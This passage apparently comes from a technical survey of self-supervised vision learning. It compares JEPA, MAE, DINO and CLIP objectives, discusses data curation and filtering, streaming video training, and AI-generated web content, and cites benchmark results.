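Checking the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so the program checks its shadows. It picks random directions, typically about a thousand, and projects the cloud onto each, which gives one number z per image. If the distribution is right, the average of e^(itz) over the batch should be close to e^(−t²/2) for every t. The penalty for one direction, in the form that Kuhn and colleagues use, is

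∫ |average of e^(itz) − e^(−t²/2)|² e^(−t²/2) dt.

If the network gives every image a representation of zero, the average is 1 for every t and the penalty works out at 0.41. A batch of 256 representations with exactly the right distribution has an average penalty of about 0.004, which comes from chance variation. Complete collapse is therefore easy to detect. Balestriero and LeCun combine the two parts as

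loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × penalty,

and recommend λ = 0.05 as a starting point. The method trained successfully on about 50 network designs.

*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) shows that partial collapse is much harder to detect this way. A random direction in a 64-dimensional space almost always lies partly within any 32-dimensional slice of it, so projections of partially collapsed representations can still look like bell curves. Das and Chaudhari constructed batches of 256 representations that used only 32 of 64 dimensions and adjusted them to minimize the penalty. A standard statistical test based on the penalty accepted 90% of these batches as round. It accepted all of the batches that used 48 dimensions, and checking more directions did not help, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 did.

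These batches were deliberately hard cases, but Das and Chaudhari also found that encoders trained with LeJEPA used far fewer dimensions than were available. They dispute the claim that the method needs little tuning, since its accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet varied by up to 7.7 points depending on λ. Their own penalty, PolarReg, checks the lengths of the representations and the angles between them separately. It matched the accuracy of a LeJEPA variant while needing 4.7 times fewer passes through ImageNet. They also don't think a perfectly round cloud is desirable. The prediction error gives ambiguous images shorter representations, which they argue is useful information. Some of LeJEPA's unevenness may therefore be a benefit.

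LeVJEPA applies LeJEPA's penalty to video. Kuhn and colleagues take one full-size view and several small crops of the same 16-frame clip, discard 95% of the patches in each at random, and train a single encoder to give all the views similar representations. Discarding patches reduces computation and helps the encoder learn better representations. ImageNet accuracy rose from 33.9% when training kept every patch to 47.6% when it kept 5% of them. LeVJEPA roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video JEPA, with 5.6 to 20.8 times less computation. However, all the views cover the same moments, so the encoder is not trained to predict the future.

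### The dispute over predicting pixels

LeCun argues specifically against predicting future pixels. Leiphone's introduction to his ECCV talk gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks into view or the light changes, and the current frame does not contain that information. LeCun concludes that a model should discard what it cannot predict and forecast only the rest.

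Developers of video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Genie take the opposite approach, which Leiphone summarises as the belief that physical laws will emerge from the pixels if the next frame is realistic enough. This is plausible because a model that has to draw a ball rolling out from behind a sofa at the right moment must keep track of the ball's position and speed. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents Genie as an example. Genie was trained on video with no record of anyone's actions, yet it learned a set of "latent actions" with consistent effects that a user can choose from to steer the scene. This is evidence that Genie learned some regularities of how scenes change, but not that it learned accurate physics.

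The room-corner example does not refute this approach, because a generator can give some probability to an empty room and some to a visitor. No training can remove the part of the loss that comes from not knowing which will happen, but this is a problem only if the unpredictable part takes up most of the network's capacity or obscures the rest of the signal. Finzi and colleagues estimated that over 99% of the information in small images was random, which suggests that this could happen. Genie shows that the two camps differ less than their slogans suggest, since it predicts a compressed representation of the next frame, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

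Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for LeCun's side in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. They compared publicly released video encoders with about 300 million parameters each. V-JEPA 2 and its successor 2.1 predict representations, VideoMAEv2 reconstructs pixels, and VideoPrism combines contrastive training on captions with masked prediction. They froze every encoder and trained the same small classifier on top. On clips of people handling objects, V-JEPA 2 identified the action in 70.1% of cases, VideoMAEv2 in 51.8% and VideoPrism in 29.9%.

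The gap widened when they damaged the video. On a second set of clips, filmed in kitchens, blanking out random blocks reduced V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy from 79% to 61% and VideoMAEv2's from 54% to 9%. They also played the kitchen clips backwards, which should turn "open" into "close". When V-JEPA 2 changed its answer, it chose an opposite action 77% of the time, compared with 61% for VideoMAEv2 and 43% for VideoPrism. V-JEPA 2 was also better than VideoMAEv2 at recognising when people only pretended to pick something up or pour it, a distinction that can depend on a tiny gap between hand and object. A model trained to predict representations can evidently still keep small details that matter.

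Differences in the models' training data, training schedules, resolutions and clip lengths seriously weaken the comparison, as Alrasheed and colleagues acknowledge. They partly checked whether the amount of data explained the result by testing the first V-JEPA, which had trained on about 2 million clips, compared with 22 million for V-JEPA 2. It scored 70.3% on the object-handling clips, almost the same as V-JEPA 2. However, clips from that dataset made up a much larger share of its training data, which may have compensated for the smaller total. The check also compares only V-JEPA models, so it cannot show how VideoMAEv2 would have done with V-JEPA's data.

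Kuhn and colleagues ran something closer to that experiment. They retrained smaller versions of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 on the same videos with the same total amount of computing, then tested the frozen encoders:

| Test | VideoMAEv2 (pixels) | V-JEPA 2 (representations) |
|---|---|---|
| Handling objects, released models (Alrasheed and colleagues) | 51.8% | 70.1% |
| Handling objects, same data and computing (Kuhn and colleagues) | 43.6% | 42.5% |
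| ImageNet photographs, same data and computing (Kuhn and colleagues) | 53.4% | 51.6% |
| Kinetics-400 human actions, same data and computing (Kuhn and colleagues) | 37.4% | 40.7% |

With an equal computing budget, V-JEPA 2's 18-point lead over VideoMAEv2 became a one-point deficit. This is the best evidence for predicting pixels, and it comes from a paper LeCun co-wrote. But it is limited because the training set was small and V-JEPA 2 uses more computing per clip, so it made fewer passes through the data. When both models made the same number of passes, V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAEv2 on ImageNet. LeVJEPA, which also learns by matching representations, scored 61.0% on ImageNet with the same computing budget, well above both. But on the object-handling clips, which depend most on motion, it scored 40.4%, and VideoMAEv2 still did better.

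The test method also affects the result. Alrasheed and colleagues report that an earlier, smaller VideoMAE reached 70.6% on the object-handling clips after all its weights were fine-tuned on labels, about the same as frozen V-JEPA 2. Training to predict pixels may therefore capture much of the relevant information in a form that a small classifier cannot use, although fine-tuning could also have taught the network what it lacked.

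Predicting representations also has drawbacks. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the extra objective that DINOv2 and DINOv3 use, in which the student predicts the teacher's output for hidden patches. Adding it to DINO improved classification and the outlining of objects at every model size. But it made smaller models worse at matching a patch in one view with the same patch in another, and they confused two similar dogs when tracking them through a video. Larger models matched patches better, but colour, edges and texture were harder to recover from their final layers. Models that reconstruct pixels kept much more of the average colour and raw pixel content in their final layers. That information would matter for finding hairline cracks in metal, even if it makes no difference when sorting photographs of dogs.

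The controlled results suggest choosing the objective according to how much of the data is predictable and how much fine detail the later task needs. They do not support a general rule that predicting pixels is wasted effort.

| Objective | Data it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Text, code and other sequences of symbols | On raw pixels, spends most of its effort on unpredictable detail |
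| Masked reconstruction (MAE) | Images, video and instrument readings in which fine detail matters | Blurred predictions; copying from nearby frames; useful information that is hard to read out without fine-tuning |
| Contrastive learning between two views | Photographs and other data for which people know which changes are harmless | Shortcuts such as colour; pushing apart examples of the same class |
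| Contrastive learning with captions (CLIP) | Web images that come with text | Neglect of whatever captions leave out |
| Self-distillation (DINO) | Photographs, especially when negative examples are impractical | Collapse if the teacher is too close to the student; weaker grasp of exact position or texture |
| JEPA | Video and other continuous recordings with a lot of unpredictable detail | Complete or partial collapse; loss of details that a later task turns out to need |

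## Selecting and ordering the data

The same training objective can succeed on ImageNet and fail on raw camera footage. ImageNet's builders chose a list of classes and collected a similar number of photographs for each. Raw footage contains many near-copies of the same scene, a lot of whatever people like to film, and very little of most other things, so engineers curate the data before training.

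### How curation works

Suppose a thousand people repost the photograph of Bruno. A network that trains on every copy gives this one dog a thousand times the weight of any other. Exact copies are easy to find, but people crop and recompress what they repost. A program can catch these altered copies too by using a pretrained network to turn every image into a representation, then keeping only one image from each set with nearly identical representations. Seventeen billion images form about 1.4 × 10²⁰ pairs, too many to compare, so the program first sorts the images into groups and looks for copies only within each group.

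Balancing keeps common subjects from crowding out rare ones. If a pool of 1,000 images has 900 selfies, 90 dogs and 10 lighthouses, a random sample of 30 will have about 27 selfies and probably no lighthouse. Taking ten of each would fix this, but the images have no labels to sort them by. A program can instead group them with k-means clustering, which places k centres among the representations, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. Crowded regions attract many centres, so the selfies may fill dozens of clusters while the lighthouses share one with church towers. The usual remedy is to cluster the centres. Each centre counts once at this second level, whether its cluster has 500 selfies or five lighthouses, and further levels make the balance more even.

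Retrieval starts from trusted examples, called seeds. For each seed, the program picks the images in the pool whose representations are most similar to the seed's. This finds useful material quickly, but only of the kinds that someone included among the seeds.

### From 17 billion images to 1.7 billion

Siméoni and colleagues used both balancing and retrieval for DINOv3. They began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform had already screened for harmful content. They clustered these images at five levels, from 200 million small clusters to 25,000 large ones, using representations from the previous model, DINOv2. Balanced sampling from this hierarchy left 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. They then added several existing research collections, including ImageNet, and images retrieved with seeds.

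They then trained a model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps and compared the results (all figures are percentages):

| Training data | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist 2021 | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

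ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions, iNaturalist tests identification of plant and animal species, and the last test is to find other photographs of the same landmark. The full mixture gained only 2.4 points on ImageNet, but 17 on species and 23 on landmarks, presumably because any one species or landmark is rare in the raw pool.

DINOv2 used retrieval to select its training images. The DINOv2 paper had already made a smaller comparison between retrieved images and a random sample of raw ones, and training on the retrieved images also gave better results on most tests. DINOv2 was the first self-supervised model to match or beat the open versions of CLIP on a range of tasks.

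The comparison in the table covers only short training runs. Their 200,000 steps would use 819 million images at the full run's batch size of 4,096. That is less than half of the balanced set and about 5% of the raw pool, and wasted images matter more in runs this short. Siméoni and colleagues also mention a separate project that scaled DINOv2 to 7 billion parameters using uncurated data. Its results were promising on tasks about whole images but disappointing on tasks that need an answer for each part of an image.

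### Where people come back in

The Instagram images were unlabelled, but people chose the seeds with later tasks in mind. Training also used ImageNet much more heavily than its size suggests. One batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet photographs. Over a million steps, this gave about 410 million views, or about 320 per photograph, compared with an average of about two at most for each image in the rest of the collection. The training ignored ImageNet's labels, but annotators had already checked that each photograph showed an object from ImageNet's list. DINOv3's ImageNet score is therefore a poor guide to what a network can learn from unselected images.

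The table shows signs of the same problem. Retrieval alone raised the ImageNet score by 1.9 points and ObjectNet by only 0.4, whereas clustering, which uses no seeds, raised ImageNet by 0.6 and ObjectNet by 2.0. We would expect this pattern if seeds mostly help with tests that resemble them. Clustering still involves some human judgement, because it uses DINOv2 to measure how similar images are, and DINOv2 was trained on images retrieved with seeds.

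This is still far less work than labelling. At five cents each, labels for 1.689 billion images would cost $84 million, and a seed set doesn't have to grow with the pool.

### When filtering stops paying

Developers of language models discard much more. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied standard filters to 670 million tokens sampled from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. A filter for English kept 28% of the tokens. RefinedWeb, a recipe that also removes repetitive pages and pages without ordinary English words, kept 13%. DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and uses a classifier to score quality, kept 2.1%.

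Filtering helps at ordinary training budgets. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens of web text did significantly better on eight common tests when the text was filtered than when it was a random sample.

Mohri and colleagues studied data filtering when computing is plentiful but data are scarce. They trained models of several sizes on the full sample and on five filtered versions, repeating the text as often as it helped. At 15 million parameters, most of the filtered sets looked likely to stay ahead of the full sample however long training lasted. But from 330 million parameters upwards, the full sample eventually beat all five. A model that has read the best 2% many times has little left to learn from it, while it can still learn from the other 98%.

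Large models could even use text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues added new documents to the training data with the words in random order. With enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with these documents than without them, except when the scrambled text was eight times as large as the original sample. The researchers expected the model to do better in that case too if it trained for longer. Their explanation is that a scrambled version of "The capital of France is Paris" still puts France near Paris.

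They estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, leaving the data unfiltered could become the best policy once training uses about 10³⁰ operations. That is roughly 170 to 330 times the earlier estimate for the largest runs of 2026, so developers have good reason to filter for now. The result also suggests that DINOv3's advantage from curation might shrink with much longer training, though nobody has shown this for images.

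### Video in the order it was filmed

Curation requires storing the data first, but a robot or a wearable camera may have to learn from footage as it arrives. *I Have a Stream* (Martinović, Knobel and Asano, 2026) tests whether self-supervised training can work this way when it starts from random weights. It uses 58 videos, 95 hours in total, filmed by people walking through cities. The first is a 12-hour walk through London.

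Training moves a window along the video. With a window of four frames and a step of two, the first batch is frames 1 to 4 and the second is frames 3 to 6. In the main experiments, the window held 2,048 frames, about nine minutes of walking at 3.75 frames per second, and moved forward one frame at a time. A frame never returned after leaving the window, but it stayed there for 2,048 steps. Each step used a random quarter of the window, so the network trained on the average frame about 512 times.

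Martinović and colleagues tried three existing objectives, then fine-tuned each network on labelled data. Cityscapes is a test of outlining objects in street scenes, scored by how much the predicted and true outlines overlap.

| Pretraining on the 12-hour video (small network) | ImageNet accuracy | Cityscapes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| MoCo v3 (contrastive), in order | 68.7% | 52.0% |
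| DINO (self-distillation), in order | 72.7% | 53.2% |
| MAE, in order | 77.1% | 61.3% |
| MAE, frames drawn at random | 77.0% | 63.5% |
| StreamMAE, in order | 77.5% | 63.8% |

On ImageNet, contrastive pretraining did worse than no pretraining. Its negative examples here were views of the same street a moment earlier or later. DINO has to sort images into categories, which is difficult when a batch contains only one kind of scene. MAE is affected least because it reconstructs each frame separately.

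In ordered video, unlike shuffled photographs, consecutive batches share nearly all their frames and the frames within each batch look alike. To separate the two effects, Martinović and colleagues shuffled ImageNet once and moved a window along the result. Consecutive batches then overlapped almost as much as in the video, but the average cosine similarity of DINOv2 representations within a batch was 0.004, against 0.665 for the London walk. MAE reached an ImageNet accuracy of 77.4% with both this stream and ordinary random batches. The overlap between batches was therefore harmless, and the similarity of frames within each batch was probably what hurt learning from the video.

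A second control used the London frames with a larger network. MAE scored 58.2% on Cityscapes after training on the frames in filming order and 68.8% after training on the same frames shuffled once. This test is more convincing than the first because only the order changed.

StreamMAE keeps MAE's objective and makes the batches more varied. It randomly changes the colours of frames, randomly skips some of the network's layers, and leaves out three quarters of the frames in each window at each step. Half the time, it proposes four regions of a frame and trains on the one that has changed most since the previous frame, which favours passers-by and new shopfronts over blank walls. For the small network on Cityscapes, leaving out frames added 0.5 points, randomly changing colours and skipping layers added 1.3, and choosing regions added 1.2.

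More video improved the results. The last row shows results for an ordinary MAE trained on shuffled ImageNet photographs for as many steps as the 95-hour run. ADE20K is another outlining test, with a wider range of scenes.

| Pretraining (larger network) | ImageNet accuracy | Cityscapes overlap | ADE20K overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMAE, 12 hours | 81.1% | 69.0% | 32.7% |
| StreamMAE, 25 hours | 81.6% | 72.5% | 35.0% |
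| StreamMAE, 50 hours | 81.9% | 73.8% | 35.6% |
| StreamMAE, 95 hours | 82.0% | 74.0% | 36.5% |
| MAE, shuffled ImageNet | 82.5% | 75.2% | 39.8% |

The last doubling added little on Cityscapes, but the window moved two frames at a time in that run, so the network also used each frame half as often. New footage mattered more than extra training. Four passes over the London walk gave 71.7% on Cityscapes, compared with 73.8% for 50 hours of mostly new video. Sampling the London walk at four times the frame rate reduced the score to 65.2%, despite four times as many training steps.

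The ImageNet column overstates how much all these models gained from pretraining, because fine-tuning used all of ImageNet's labels and a network of the same size reached 78.5% with no pretraining. When Martinović and colleagues froze the encoder after the 12-hour video and trained only a small classifier, StreamMAE reached 47.1%, compared with 37.3% for plain MAE in filming order and 46.4% for MAE on randomly drawn frames. The remedies thus removed the loss in accuracy from learning in order, but video of a single walk through London is still poor training for recognising the objects ImageNet covers.

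StreamMAE also roughly matched or beat training on random batches of the same frames when the video came from kitchen recordings, dashcams and one person's daily life. All of this footage came from moving cameras. A fixed camera in a quiet corridor would give the program far fewer changing regions to choose from.

### AI-generated pages and pictures

AI-generated text is also becoming more common on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026, and corrected for the detectors' known errors. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

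Other counts differ widely. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, puts the share at 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages only in English. Both teams used the same archive and the Open Pangram detector. But Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged for significant signs of AI, without correcting for the detector's errors, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with under 500 characters of text. Bestvater and colleagues also found signs of AI in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, finds that about half of new English-language articles are mainly AI-generated and that this share has been steady for five quarters. Even a steady share of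 new articles can raise the share in the whole archive, as new articles join older pages written by people.

AI text is less common on sites that many others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 11.6% for the most central sites and 27.5% for the least central. Filtering by links would be crude, however, because the two least central groups hold 70% of all pages. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, whose knowledge may exist nowhere else.

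Measurements of images are much narrower. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in three European countries in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, but only 13 Instagram posts did. Search results favour whatever attracts viewers, so neither figure measures the share of AI-generated imagery on the whole platform.

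Whether such material harms the models trained on it depends on what else they train on. The usual worry is "model collapse", in which generative models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier ones. (It is unrelated to the collapse of representations.) Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows a lighthouse, and a generator trained on the photographs draws lighthouses with the same probability. If the next generator learns only from 1,000 of its pictures, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none shows a lighthouse, and then later generators cannot learn to draw one. Keeping the original photographs in the training set prevents this.

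Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another took it as evidence that letting data accumulate can prevent collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions wrongly assume that developers throw away all real data after each generation. But they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

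*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that keeping the real data can prevent collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models collapse anyway. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of real data must stay high enough, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites another in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Synthetic data passed 0.1% of the web long ago and language models have kept improving, so that result cannot apply directly to current practice, where developers filter their data heavily.

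But the case for skipping the filter is weaker on today's web. Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023, when AI text was rare. They warned that false text that looks just like good text could do harm, and found little of it in their archive. AI-generated pages could contain much more of it.

There is less evidence about models that learn representations of images. *Dealing with Synthetic Data Contamination in Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports a "catastrophic performance loss" when AI-generated images contaminated the data of models that keep learning as new data arrive. A robot that learns from its own camera would largely avoid this problem, so sensor data now has an advantage over web data that it didn't have in 2020.

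### Signs of bad selection

An engineer can often detect poor data from a few cheap training runs:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| New data help no more than another pass over the old | The new data mostly repeat what the model has already seen |
| A larger model does no better than a small one | Too little variety, at least within each batch |
| Good results on common things, poor ones on rare things | An unbalanced pool |
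| Gains only on tests that resemble the seeds | Retrieval that is too narrow |
| Fine-tuning works better from random weights | An objective that does not suit the data |

The second sign was very clear with the London video. When networks were trained on it in filming order with plain MAE, the larger one scored 58.2% on Cityscapes and the smaller one 61.3%. With StreamMAE's changes, the larger network scored higher, at 69.0% compared with 63.8%.

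These signs can also mislead. During DINOv3's training on curated images, accuracy on ImageNet kept rising, but the model got worse at outlining objects after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues fixed this without changing the data, by adding a loss that kept the similarities between an image's patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. A useful check before blaming the data is to run the same training on a collection already known to work, such as shuffled ImageNet. If the problem persists there, better selection is unlikely to fix it.

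## Testing the two approaches on web images

The web supplies billions of pictures with captions attached, which makes images convenient for comparing training on unlabelled data with training on cheap labels. A researcher can train one network on the pictures with their captions and another on the same pictures alone. Until 2025, the best-known networks of the two kinds had trained on different pictures. Developers of systems that answer questions about images mostly chose CLIP and its descendants, which learn from captions, over DINO, which learns from pictures alone. The CLIP networks gave better answers, but nobody could tell whether the captions or the amount of data explained the difference.

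*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the original CLIP was trained on 33 times as many samples as the original DINO. CLIP made 32 passes through 400 million captioned images, or 12.8 billion samples, while DINO made 300 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or 384 million samples.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison uses the same images, network size and design, number of samples and test procedure for both approaches. An image that the network trains on four times counts as four samples. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) also keeps the input resolution the same, and notes that the original settings of the methods it compares were too different for a direct comparison.

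Differences in training images and image resolution can each change the result. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong et al., 2025) lists the sources of the 142 million images used to train DINOv2. About a million were included because they resembled the training images of the outlining test ADE20K, and another million because they resembled those of NYU Depth, a test of estimating distances. This gave DINOv2 an advantage on both tests that was unrelated to training without captions. SigLIP 2, a caption-trained model from Google, averaged 56.3% on a set of question-answering tests with images 224 pixels wide and 62.0% with images 384 pixels wide.

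The amount of computation is harder to equalise. DINOv2 and DINOv3 cut two large crops and eight small ones from each picture, which gives the student network 2 × 256 + 8 × 49 = 904 patches to process. A CLIP model with patches of the same size processes one picture of 256 patches and a short caption. When both train on the same number of samples, the DINO-style model does at least three times as much computation. A comparison at equal sample counts therefore suits someone who is short of images rather than computing power.

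### Two billion images, with and without captions

Fan and colleagues, mostly at Meta and New York University, ran the largest matched comparison. They used two billion captioned images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of the data behind CLIP. They trained CLIP models on the images and captions, and used DINOv2's method to train other models, called Web-DINO, on the images alone. They trained both kinds in five sizes, from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, with one pass through the images for each model.

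To test a model, they froze it and connected it to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, through a small adapter that converts image representations into inputs the language model can use. They then trained the adapter and the language model on examples of questions about images. The average score covers 16 benchmarks:

| Parameters | Web-DINO (images only) | CLIP (images and captions) |
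|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| 2 billion | 50.8 | 53.0 |
| 3 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| 5 billion | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| 7 billion | 53.9 | 53.0 |

CLIP levelled off after 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO kept improving and passed it at 5 billion. That lead is only 0.3 points, and CLIP's score changes by more than that between neighbouring sizes for no obvious reason. Web-DINO's steady improvement across all five sizes is better evidence in its favour than either of its wins.

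The set-up may partly explain CLIP's plateau. Fan and colleagues used one training recipe for every model size, without tuning it for a CLIP model with 7 billion parameters. Two billion samples may also be too few. The MetaCLIP project's own ViT-G model, which has just under 2 billion parameters, trained on 12.8 billion samples and scored 54.8 on the same tests, more than any of the CLIP models in the table.

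The 16 benchmarks fall into four groups of four. "Vision-centric" questions are about, for example, how many objects there are or which is closer. The last column shows results for the largest Web-DINO after four passes through the images instead of one.

| Type of question | Web-DINO 1B | CLIP 1B | Web-DINO 7B | CLIP 7B | Web-DINO 7B, 8 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
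| Knowledge | 46.1 | 46.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| Text and charts | 23.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 | 35.3 | 39.4 |
| Vision-centric | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

At 1 billion parameters, nearly all of CLIP's lead came from questions about text and charts. At 7 billion, Web-DINO still trailed CLIP by four points on those questions but led by six on vision-centric ones. Training on 8 billion samples raised its average to 55.2, almost entirely by improving its results on text. Fan and colleagues also trained CLIP models of the same size on more samples, and found that Web-DINO stayed ahead on average and closed the gap on text.

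They then trained masked autoencoders on the same two billion images. Their average score rose from 49.2 at 1 billion parameters to 51.5 at 5 billion, so the benefit of size does not depend on DINOv2's objective. These models were better than Web-DINO at text and charts at every size tested, but worse on average from 2 billion parameters up.

Larger models did not perform better when the training images were too uniform. Web-DINO models trained only on ImageNet averaged 46.4, 46.0, 46.4 and 46.3 at 1, 2, 3 and 5 billion parameters. Someone who ran only this experiment would have concluded that training on images alone does not scale.

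### Learning to read without captions

It is surprising that a network can learn anything about text without captions, but many web images contain writing, for example on signs, packages and charts. Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to find such images. Half of the collection (50.3%) contained readable text, and 1.3% showed charts, tables or documents. They trained Web-DINO models with 2 billion parameters on each subset, repeating images to reach two billion samples:

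| Model and training images | Average | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO, images with text | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO, charts and documents only | 53.7 | 40.4 |
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 |

The third model saw only about 26 million different images, about 77 times each, and still beat CLIP at text and charts. Changing the choice of images had a larger effect than captions did.

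This comparison is unfair to CLIP, which did not get the selected images and might have benefited from them just as much. The model that selected them had also learned from human-written text. Training only on charts and documents helped a smaller network less. At 1 billion parameters, it raised the average score from 49.0 to 49.4 and lowered the score on one vision-centric benchmark from 37.3 to 21.3.

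The average of 53.4 in the table is doubtful because it includes a score of 31.4 on MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about images. The same model also scored 31.4 on a different test, ChartQA, and all the other models in the study scored between about 10 and 22 on MathVista, so this looks like a copying error. If the MathVista score were 16, the average would be 52.4, slightly below CLIP's.

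Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison at a much smaller scale. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images for 20 passes, using networks of about 86 million parameters. With a linear probe, the two recognised ImageNet classes about equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). But CLIP was more accurate than DINO at identifying car models (74.7% vs 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% vs 43.0%), probably because captions often name the model or species, while similar cars differ little in their pixels. DINO was two points better at identifying flowers, though, so captions did not help with every fine distinction.

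When Liu and colleagues connected the two networks to a language model, CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions that require reading text in an image. The scores differed by less than half a point on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts.

Fan and colleagues used 200 times as many images as Liu and colleagues, 10 to 40 times as many samples, and networks 12 to 80 times as large. At both scales, captions help question answering most when the task requires reading, but in Fan and colleagues' results this advantage shrinks as label-free models grow. A laboratory with the four processors and three days that Liu and colleagues used would still do better with captions if its task involves text or product names.

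### Why longer training damaged local features

Training on more samples improved Web-DINO's answers but made it worse at outlining objects and estimating distances. When the 7-billion-parameter model's training increased from 2 to 8 billion samples, its overlap score for outlining objects on ADE20K fell from 49.1% to 42.1%, and its error in estimating distances rose by 29%. Its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 86.0% to 86.5%.

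The same problem appeared in DINOv3, whose outlining got worse during its main training run on about 4.1 billion samples. Siméoni and colleagues found that the representations of individual patches had become less distinct. Early in training, the representation of a patch on Bruno's ear would mainly resemble those of other patches of the dog, but later it would also resemble those of unrelated patches elsewhere in the picture.

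Their remedy, the extra loss that ties the similarities between patches to those in an earlier version of the network, is called Gram anchoring. It adds up the squared differences over every pair of patches in an image:

loss = Σᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ now − sᵢⱼ earlier)².

Suppose one patch is on Bruno's ear, one on his flank and one on the sand. In the earlier version, the similarities were 0.8 for ear and flank, 0.1 for ear and sand, and 0.1 for flank and sand. They are now 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, so the loss is 2 × (0² + 0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.82. Training reduces the loss by making the sand less similar to the dog again. The loss depends only on similarities, so the network can keep changing the representation of each patch as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

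Siméoni and colleagues added this loss only after the first million steps, and it repaired much of the damage within 10,000 more. The best results came from giving the earlier network images at twice the resolution, which produces cleaner similarities. The overlap score on ADE20K rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. The earlier network has to come from before the damage. Networks from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked equally well, but one from a million steps gave worse results.

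Gram anchoring treats the symptom, and *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cause. Networks like DINOv2 summarise the whole image in one extra representation, which gives some patches more weight than others. Dai and colleagues found that most of the weight goes to a few telling patches, such as an animal's eyes and mouth. They show mathematically that the training signal a patch receives from the whole-image objective through this representation is proportional to its weight. Measurements agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.925 between the two. The other patches learn little about what the image shows, and outlining errors were most common in those patches.

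The CODI method mixes 10% of the teacher's whole-image output into the target for every hidden patch, so that each patch receives some of that output whatever its weight. CODI improved on DINOv2 in seven kinds of test when both were trained on the same data. These tests used networks of up to about 300 million parameters trained on ImageNet. The decay is worst in much larger models, so CODI still has to be tested at DINOv3's scale.

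### DINOv3 against captions and labels

The strongest caption-trained rivals in Siméoni and colleagues' tests were SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder. SigLIP 2 trained on about 45 billion samples and the largest Perception Encoder on 86 billion, which is 11 and 21 times as many as DINOv3. All three networks stayed frozen in these tests:

| Test | DINOv3 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
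| ImageNet accuracy | 88.4% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions | 79.0% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| iNaturalist 2021, plant and animal species | 89.8% | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| ADE20K, overlap of outlines | 55.9% | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| NYU Depth, error (lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.590 | 0.494 |
| Oxford landmarks, finding other photographs | 60.7% | 32.7% | 25.1% |
| VOC 2007, locating objects without training | 66.1% | 14.2% | 20.5% |

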